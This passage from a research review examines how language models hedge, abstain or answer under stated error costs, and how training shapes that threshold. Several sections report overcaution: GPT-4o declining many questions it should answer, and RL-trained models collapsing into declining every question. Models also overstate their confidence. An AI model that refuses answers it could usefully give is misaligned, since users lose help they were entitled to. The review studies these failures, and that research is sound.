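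The stakes reduced the share of questions people answered when advice was available from 98% to 92%, and the number of times they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. These are ratios of about 1.1 and 1.2, well short of the 1.5 that hedging needs in the two-group example. But 10 cents is tiny compared with a hospital stay, and the advice gave people no reason to doubt it. Marcoccia and colleagues show how strongly people are drawn to a ready answer, and a hedge would have to overcome that. An experiment that independently varied the stakes and whether answers were hedged would test the case for hedging much more directly.

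### Whether the words match the model's confidence

Even an ideal reader needs informative hedges, and models often fail to supply them. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. For instance, the incomplete version of "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" left out his name. The models had no instruction to express doubt. Their wrong answers contained no hedge 75% of the time, with individual models ranging from 61% to 83%. When a detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, and only 6% of the answers they did give stated an assumption or mentioned the gap.

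In this study, hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged answers 60%. With C = 0, the student should act on both kinds of answer and the patient on neither. The hedge would help only users whose threshold lies between 36% and 60%, which corresponds to an error cost between about 0.56 and 1.5. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely and ran them with little or no reasoning, so these figures probably understate what the models can do, but they do describe what a user sees by default under such settings.

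Models hedge more when asked to, but the meaning of their hedges is unstable. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use a hedge when it was uncertain. To estimate the model's real confidence in a statement, they sampled further answers to the same question and checked how many contradicted the statement. They then averaged this confidence across all statements containing a given phrase, such as "I think".

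The average from one set of questions predicted GPT-5's confidence in new questions from the same set to within about 11 percentage points, but the error rose to 26 points for a different set. Someone who learns from trivia questions what the assistant means by "probably" may therefore misjudge the same word in a reply about medicines. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so a hedge may reliably signal some doubt while giving very little information about how much. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between sets dropped from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements.

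Readers add further uncertainty when they interpret an AI's wording. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest probability that the wording suggested. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to emphatic phrases than speakers of the other languages did, although the bilinguals in the earlier experiment relied on emphatic answers most in Japanese. The two groups read different phrases, but the contrast suggests that the probability people infer may not predict how much they rely on an answer.

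Percentages are less vague than words, and a user needs something close to a percentage to apply a threshold. But Terranova and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by hedged wording and then the percentages the models gave. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and calibration improved with size, so the largest current models may do better. An assistant could also calculate the percentage from internal probabilities or repeated samples instead of letting the model write one.

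Yona and colleagues aim for faithful wording, which matches the model's confidence in each answer. They consider this more achievable than wording that matches the truth, because it depends only on information inside the model. Faithful wording would fix many of the failures above. But a faithful "I'm sure" means only that the model would give the same answer if asked again. If the model makes the same mistake about two medicines every time, its wording can be faithful while it gives the patient a dangerous answer with certainty. A user can compare a stated probability with a threshold only if that probability matches how often the answers are right.

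### Writing hedges that people can use

One way to address these problems is to train the assistant on how its words affect a listener. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) developed such a method, *LACIE*. A speaker model writes several answers to a trivia question, and a listener model without access to the right answer accepts or rejects each one based on its wording. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects. When people replaced the listener model in a test, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones.

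This is good evidence that training can make wording more useful to readers, although the models are now old. Rewards for calibrated confidence, by contrast, improve the stated number but don't account for how people interpret it. The listener in *LACIE* has no stakes, so the method teaches the speaker to separate right answers from wrong ones but not to help students and patients react differently. A developer could extend it by simulating one listener who loses 0.5 from a mistake and another who loses 30, and rewarding each answer by what both would gain or lose from their decisions.

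The simplest kind of hedge, a disclaimer on every answer, is close to useless. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and always adds that it can make mistakes, the reader still knows only that the answer has an 80% chance of being right. The disclaimer is the same whether a particular answer has a 99% or a 60% chance of being right. Some people will learn to skip it and miss the warning when it matters, while those who obey it will check many answers that were good enough. In the two-group example with C = 0, the student and the patient should react differently only when the assistant's confidence is between 0.33 and 0.97, but the disclaimer appears at every level of confidence.

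A more promising hedge names the check to make before acting. *U-Lens* (2026), which studies long replies, points out that people who notice a sign of doubt must still work out which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them. In the case of the two medicines, the assistant could do this work for the user by saying, "My best guess is that they're safe together, but there's about a 40% chance I'm wrong. That may be good enough for revision. Before you take them, I'd check with a pharmacist, giving both names and mentioning any other medicines or kidney problems."

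The check applies only to someone about to take the medicines, so it gives the patient something to do without putting off the student. A useful hedge has to produce this difference in reaction. The patient also doesn't need to know that 97% is the right threshold. If calling the pharmacist takes effort worth 0.5 and always produces the right answer, the patient has a net gain of 0.5 from calling and gains nothing from ignoring the guess.

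This advantage is plausible but still needs testing with people who have something to lose. The user must also be able to carry out the check that the assistant suggests. Telling a parent with a sick child to call a pharmacist doesn't help if there is no pharmacist to call, so the assistant should give the probability along with the check.

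## Whether models change their behaviour when told the stakes

Asking about or inferring a user's stakes helps only if the model then acts on them. If the model would decline or answer regardless of the user's reply, asking wastes the user's time and doesn't reduce the risk of harm.

Researchers can test whether the stakes affect a model's behaviour by telling it the exact penalty for a mistake and checking whether it declines to answer more often as the penalty increases.

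### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. This rewards guessing, because a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed that each question should include its own scoring rule instead. Dongsun Moon describes and tests the proposal in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t, a threshold set in the prompt. At t = 0.75, for example, the prompt tells the model to abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be right, and that abstaining counts as 75% correct.

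This is the threshold rule from the first section with C = 0, expressed in different units. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to error costs of 1, 3 and 9. In the first section's units, a model that declines every question scores 0, so a negative score means users with that error cost would have been better off without the model.

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four leading models released in 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. All four declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. According to the figures Moon quotes, their scores ranged from −0.05 (Gemini 3 Pro) to −0.31 (GPT-5) at an error cost of 3, and from −1.01 (Claude Opus 4.5) to −1.50 (Gemini 3 Pro) at an error cost of 9. A model that answered every question and got 80% right would score −1 at an error cost of 9.

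A negative score could mean that the model doesn't use the threshold, or that it uses the threshold but overestimates its own accuracy. To tell which, researchers have to vary the stakes while keeping the questions the same, and measure the model's confidence separately.

### Tests in which the penalty made little difference

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions and told them how many points they would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could never gain by answering. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. At the other extreme, where a wrong answer lost nothing, they refused some questions when they should have guessed.

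The researchers then removed the question and had the models either pick one of four options at random or refuse, with the same points as before. When a right pick earned nothing, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently do the arithmetic, so Wu and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble combining it with answering the question and estimating how likely the answer was to be right.

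To test this, they compared four kinds of prompt. The table gives the average score per question across the six models. MedQA contains medical licensing questions, MMLU covers 57 school and university subjects, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Prompt | MedQA, L = 8 | MMLU, L = 8 | GPQA, L = 8 | GPQA, L = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 | 0.41 |
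| Stakes stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Stakes stated, all three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Stakes stated, a separate prompt for each step | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Stating the stakes barely helped, even when the prompt listed the steps. Splitting the steps into separate prompts helped a great deal when the penalty for a mistake was large, partly because it led the models to calculate expected values. In one sampled reply, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and answered. In another, a model with the same confidence skipped the calculation, mentioned that the penalty was large and declined. But even with separate prompts, MMLU was the only benchmark on which the models beat a policy of declining every question, and they beat it only slightly. Separate prompts also made results slightly worse when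 the penalty was small, because the models declined questions on which any guess was worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues found that newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, barely changed their behaviour when told the penalty for a wrong answer. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and the questions from school maths to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models answered almost every question at every penalty. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either, which is appropriate because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right.

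The models' decisions about whether to answer also conflicted with their own confidence estimates. At a penalty of 10 or more, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 67%, yet at these penalties its decisions agreed with this rule on only 26% of questions. An instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model states may differ from whatever drives its decision.

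### What does change how often models decline

A model's confidence affects whether it declines to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions. When it had to choose an option, it was right 63.7% of the time. When it could also decline, it declined to answer 56.6% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Its confidence in the forced round predicted which questions it would decline far better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer and to decline, although the prompt gave no threshold, only the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry.

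The researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model, by adding or subtracting a "confidence" direction in its activations, much as Cahyono and Subramanian did with stakes. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence in the options, and about a quarter from changes in how it acted at a given level of confidence.

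In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. Moon reports that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the best guess has at least a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered every question at that threshold.

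Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to these decisions. Roughly, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when

stated threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this happens at a stated threshold of only about 46%. By the same formula, GPT-4o treated a threshold of 10% as if it were about 60%, and at a threshold of 90% it would usually decline even if it was certain. It used both numbers, but it gave its own confidence nearly twice the weight of the instruction and started from a strong bias towards declining.

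Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also found that some numbers in a prompt matter more than others. They asked GPT-5 mini questions about mostly obscure facts and told it how many points it would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a non-answer. The fourth column below gives the threshold implied by each set of points.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Declining | Best threshold | Share of given answers that were wrong |
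|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 41.8% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made the model answer only when it was almost certain, but it had no visible effect on the error rate. Raising the reward for declining had a clear effect, but one that was still far too small. With a reward of 40 points for declining, the model should have declined every question, yet it still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right. It probably responded to the reward as a sign that declining was welcome rather than as a quantity to weigh. This matters for an assistant because real stakes usually resemble the penalty, in that a patient's situation, for example, makes a wrong answer worse without making a non-answer any better.

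The wording of the option to decline can matter more than either number in the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions, using Kalai and colleagues' rule. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the share by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make models decline more often.

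| Prompt at a threshold of 0.75 | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
| Same threshold, explained as a 3-point penalty | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Rule plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The models already declined 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, so they had little room to decline more. But four other open models, which declined between 38% and 66% with the same line, increased this by at most 3.4 percentage points as the threshold rose. Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent threshold could produce, such as declining a question at 0.5 and answering it at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, between 1.4% and 40.1% of questions showed such reversals, depending on the model. An auditor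 who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that a model was being careful because of an error cost of 3, when it would have declined nearly as often at an error cost of 1.

### Evidence that models can follow stated stakes

The best evidence on the other side comes from emergency medicine. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, for 18 configurations. The models were given written descriptions of patients and asked whether to send each one to an emergency department. The prompts described in ordinary language how bad it was to miss an emergency compared with sending someone unnecessarily, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

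If missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the best rule is to send the patient to emergency care whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + r). At a ratio of 10:1, that is about 9%. In separate conversations that did not mention the stakes, the researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. They then calculated which ratio best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities, and compared this with the ratio in the prompt.

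The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range when they could reason before replying. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the ratio with little or no reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every level of reasoning, but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

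Stating the ratio also improved triage. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5-mini, caught 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of the other patients. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it caught about one and a half times that share of emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not reproduce the service's instructions, and the 64 emergencies were variations on a smaller number of written cases.

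When no ratio was stated, the models' decisions implied ratios that varied widely between models and even between reasoning levels of the same model. A developer who says nothing about stakes therefore still gets some level of error tolerance, but can't easily tell what it is.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates of success, but all the models overestimated their chances. The researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a piece of code, and chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1, so a model should have accepted any contract on which it was at least 50% likely to succeed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only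 about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and its profits stayed near zero.

The contract experiment kept the stakes fixed, so it does not test whether a model responds to them. Wang and colleagues found that models' decisions matched their stated confidence well at penalties up to about 5 and diverged from it only at 10 or more. A model can therefore look rational when the penalty for an error is 1 and still answer the same way when it is 30. The contract experiment does show that a model can use its confidence sensibly and still choose badly because that confidence is too high. Telling the model the stakes would not correct its overconfidence.

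### Model size, task and wording

More capable models seem to respond better to the same instruction. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. When Moon gave four small open models similar questions with the same rule, none clearly declined more at the higher threshold. Yamin and colleagues likewise found that small models had to reason before replying if they were to follow a stated ratio, while GPT-5.4 could follow it without reasoning first.

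But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini's results varied between studies. It followed the ratios in the triage study when it could reason, yet it answered almost everything in the test by Wang and colleagues and did not respond to a hundredfold increase in the penalty in the test by Zong and colleagues. The tasks differed, and the model's reasoning settings may have differed too.

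In triage, both choices are ordinary recommendations, and the model has to judge only how ill the patient is. In the other tests, it has to judge whether its own answer is right and then possibly withhold it, which may be harder. The models Wu and colleagues tested chose well in a gamble that did not involve their own answers, but poorly when the gamble was on an answer they had given.

One of Moon's experiments supports this explanation. He showed each of the 12 small models its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model did not have to estimate anything. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. When he removed the question and the answer and described only "a quiz question", the average rose to 0.182. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat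 larger model, did better, scoring 0.46 with its own answer in view. But when it had to answer questions in the ordinary way with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased declining by only 3.4 points.

Wording has a large effect on how often models decline, but usually a smaller one on how they respond to the stakes. Yamin and colleagues got similar results whether they stated a cost ratio or the equivalent probability threshold. Gemma 3 27B is an exception. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that led Gemma to decline every question at a threshold of 100%. A developer could search for a good prompt this way, but would have to repeat the search for each new model.

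The triage test used the newest models in these studies, but developers have released stronger ones since. The obvious next experiment would give these stronger models questions they can answer or decline, using the triage study's seven cost ratios. If the type of task explains the difference in results, an assistant might do better if its instructions presented declining as a recommendation to the user. For the two medicines, the developer could have the model first estimate the probability that they are safe together. A separate prompt could then ask it to choose between telling the user they are safe and sending the user to a pharmacist, given that a wrong "safe" is 30 times as bad as a right one is good. This would combine the separate steps that helped in Wu and colleagues' test with the kind of choice that models handled well in triage.

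### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have ordinary software make the decision instead of the model. The model supplies an answer and a confidence estimate, and the software compares the estimate with the threshold. Moon tested a version of this approach.

1. The model gives its best answer, with an instruction never to abstain.
2. In a new conversation, the software shows the model this answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability that the model assigns to "true".
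3. The software converts this figure into a realistic chance of being right, using earlier questions with known answers. If the answers scored around 0.95 were right 70% of the time, for instance, 0.95 becomes 0.70.
4. It gives the user the answer if the converted figure exceeds L/(1 + L), and otherwise declines.

The error penalty in the last step can come from a fixed policy, clues in the conversation or the user's reply to a question. Raising the penalty never makes this system answer more questions, whatever the model does. The table compares the system's results with those of the "I abstain" prompt on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 small models.

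| Threshold | Answered with the "I abstain" prompt | Of these, right | Answered with the external threshold | Of these, right | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | 0.02 (uncertain) |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the gain came mostly from answering many more questions, since users with an error cost of 1 benefit from answers that are right 71% of the time. At 0.9, it came from withholding answers that were too likely to be wrong. The models could answer too few questions reliably enough to be of much use to someone like the patient, whose threshold is 0.97, but the software at least detected this.

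The conversion in step 3 is essential because, without it, the external threshold scored about −0.4 per question at an error penalty of 3, well below the 0 a model gets for declining everything. When Wang and colleagues applied a threshold to unconverted stated confidence, every model improved at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09. Qwen3-Next-Think, whose stated confidence averaged 94%, improved only from −0.79 to −0.37 because so many of its wrong answers cleared the threshold. All ten models remained below zero on the hardest questions.

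The conversion also makes the system depend on the questions used to build it. Moon built one from TriviaQA, which contains general trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known people and works. At a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored lower than it would have by declining them all. It scored about 0.28 per question less than the "I abstain" prompt. A system built from PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

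The likely reason is that the same raw score corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of question. Suppose answers that the model scores at 0.95 are right 80% of the time on familiar trivia but only 50% of the time on obscure facts. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a system tuned on the trivia would give both kinds of answer. The trivia answers would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points each, and the obscure ones 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.

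This is a serious problem for a general assistant, whose users ask about everything and change what they ask from month to month. The problem is smaller for a narrow product. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could choose its threshold from a modest sample of cases reviewed by its own clinicians, and re-estimate it if the relationship between the model's figures and real outcomes changes. For one model in Moon's study, 200 labelled questions were enough to beat declining everything at a threshold of 0.75, though 100 were not. A pharmacy service could probably collect 200, but it would need more to check a threshold of 0.97, because wrong answers above that level are rare.

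### Training a model on stated thresholds

Moon also trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to apply the rule itself, by fine-tuning it on examples rather than by reinforcement learning. The examples used 2,276 trivia questions, each given once with a stated threshold of 0.5 and once with 0.9. The model was supposed to answer only if its converted confidence exceeded the threshold, and otherwise to reply "I don't know". Moon then tested it at thresholds it had not seen.

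The model answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 31% at 0.5, 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75, whereas a model that had learned the rule would have answered most often at 0.3. Training it on four thresholds instead of two, which also meant more examples, produced more sensible answer rates of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It then scored better than it would have by declining every question at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training, but not at 0.75. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better when trained on the original two thresholds. Training raised its score at an unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.05 to 0.09, though Moon ran this only once.

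The trained caution was also easy to undo. When Moon added a line asking OLMo 3 to keep its reply to a few words, the share of questions the model answered at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 1% to more than 90%. Training on four thresholds did not prevent this. A user who wanted a short reply would have received a guess on almost every question, even though the prompt still stated a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

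## How each policy can be trained

Developers can train a model to decline in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, as in Moon's experiment with OLMo 3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer has to build the policy into the examples or the scores, which is much easier for some of the four policies than for others.

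### A fixed tolerance

*R-Tuning* (2023) is an early supervised method that researchers still use widely. According to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), the developer first finds the questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tunes it to reply "I don't know" to them. The trained models were much more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered every question.

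The error tolerance in this method depends on which questions the developer gives the target "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the model answers each question 256 times and the target is "I don't know" only if every answer is wrong. If the model gets a question right once in 256 attempts, the target is still the correct answer, which suits only users who lose almost nothing from a mistake. To train for users who lose three times as much from a mistake as they gain from a correct answer, a developer could use "I don't know" for every question that the model gets right less than 75% of the time.

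Training on such a list can also make a model far too cautious on other subjects. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on factual questions and then gave it school maths problems. It declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right before this training.

*TruthRL* uses reinforcement learning instead. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so the error cost is 1 and the best threshold is 0.5. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", training makes "I don't know" more likely. A two-way reward gives both −1, so neither is favoured, and models trained with it soon stopped declining.

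On factual questions with search results supplied, this training reduced Llama's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-way reward produced more right answers (60.3%) but twice as many wrong ones (39.5%).

Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for declining. If that reward is a, answering is worthwhile when 2p − 1 ≥ a, so p must be at least (1 + a)/2.

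| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value per question at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | −0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | +0.03 |

The conclusion that a reward of 0 works best comes from scoring all three models at an error cost of 1, the cost this reward matches. For users with an error cost of 3, only the model trained with a threshold of 0.75 is better than declining everything.

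In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on hard maths problems, varying the penalty for a wrong answer. The last three columns below adjust their results for how much a wrong answer would harm each of three users.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value at L = 0.5 | Value at L = 10 | Value at L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
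| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 0.83 | −0.25 | −2.53 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.84 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.61 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

The penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors while losing very few right answers, so even users with low stakes gained slightly. The penalty of 10 helped users with high stakes but left everyone else worse off. It was still not enough for someone like the patient, who can accept an error rate of about 3%, because 4.2% of the model's answers with that penalty were wrong.

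### How training can collapse into declining everything

Raising the penalty further can make the model useless. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth. With a penalty of 10, it soon declined 97% of the easy puzzles, though this later fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can learn to decline questions it should answer. Suppose a model gets half of its training questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4.5 and declining scores 0, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. It should therefore answer the first half and decline the rest. Answers score an average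 of 0.45 on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones, so a model that starts by answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, and the quickest way to improve is to answer less often. If the decision to answer depends partly on a general tendency that affects all questions, the model also stops answering the easy ones.

The easy questions should eventually reverse this, but they have less effect as the model answers less often, because it learns from the replies it actually writes. If the model answers with probability a, the training signal on the decision to answer is proportional to a(1 − a), so it becomes about 25 times weaker as a falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which ought to pull a back up, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens by the same factor. The average reward still rises from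 −1.5 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady progress.

They reproduced the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 questions that it could answer well. Within ten updates, the median probability that it would answer fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01. It was still right at least 94% of the time when they forced it to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1. A larger model, which they trained only once, collapsed just as quickly and took more than 6,000 updates to recover.

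Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. Developers can check their own data for this risk before training, because answering everything loses points when the model's average accuracy is below L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. On the logic puzzles, a model trained without a penalty was right about 84% of the time, so answering everything loses points at any penalty above about 5. This fits the trouble that Mohamadi and colleagues had at penalties of 10 and 20.

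A common step in reinforcement learning can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Many methods, including the one behind *TruthRL*, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven replies in a group of eight are "I don't know" and the other is a wrong answer. Before the division, the wrong answer is 0.875 below average with a penalty of 1 and 7.875 below with a penalty of 9. After the division, it scores −2.65 in both cases, and a single right answer in its place would score +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although with a penalty of 9 the threshold should be 90%. *TruthRL* avoids the problem because its penalty is 1, and Mohamadi and colleagues used a method without the division.

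### A tolerance that varies between users

Inferring and asking both need a threshold that changes with the user's stakes. Three research groups have tried to train one with reinforcement learning by varying the penalty for mistakes and stating it in the prompt, but in each case the model's behavior barely changed with the stated penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on maths problems and told it the penalty for a wrong answer, which was 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The share of problems it declined was 8 percentage points higher at a penalty of 10 than at 0. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, the difference was 34 points. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model that was told the penalty.

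Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each question and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). Their model declined about equally often at every threshold, even at 0, where it should always have answered. The choice of thresholds may have contributed to this, because the penalty rises from 1 at a threshold of 0.5 to 99 at 0.99, and its average over the whole range is infinite. A model that ignored the threshold would therefore do best by answering only when it was certain.

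*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared four variants of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The variants differed in how many replies the training compared at a time, whether the model practised each question at one threshold or three, and whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes gave a consistent gain over three repeats. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 percentage points with the penalty matched to the prompt in training and by 2.2 points with a fixed penalty, so the small drop probably came from the wording of the prompt.

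Part of the explanation may be that the penalty can cancel out. In this study's units, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so the two always differ by 1. If all eight replies to a question are answers, raising the threshold t lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average reward removes the change. The threshold affects training directly only when the eight replies include both answers and non-answers. The study also used only 504 training questions, so a larger run might work better.

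Training a separate answer selector produced a clearer gain in the same study. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 questions, and a second copy, the selector, learned to predict which were right. At test time, the system gave an answer only if the selector's estimate exceeded the threshold. The baseline was a filter like Moon's, based on the original model's own judgment.

| System | TriviaQA: answered | Of these, wrong | NQ-Open: answered | Of these, wrong |
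|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter based on the original model | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

These figures combine results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Most of the extra coverage on TriviaQA came at 0.85, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% of them and got 11.3% of its answers wrong. Training three selectors took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

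On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the selector still scored worse than declining everything. At a threshold of 0.65, for example, 45.7% of its answers were wrong, but users with that threshold can accept at most 35%. The researchers had trained and calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, so it had the same difficulty with new subjects that Moon found. Part of the shortfall came from the automatic grader, which rejected some valid answers. After the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's score was too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than declining.

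A selector suits a variable tolerance because the developer can change the threshold for each user without retraining anything. If a product needs only two or three tolerances, the developer could instead train one model for each and choose between them. The developer should not then pass the questions one model declines to another. Mohamadi and colleagues built such a chain, in which a model trained with a penalty of 10 passed the questions it declined to models trained with successively lower penalties. The chain got 90.0% of the maths problems right and 10.0% wrong, almost as many errors as the model trained with no penalty made.

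### How much data a high threshold needs

Weak results at high thresholds may also reflect a lack of training data. *Answer or Abstain* calculates how far the best possible learner falls short of a perfect score after a given number of examples. The calculation assumes yes-or-no questions, error-free labels and the worst-case set of questions.
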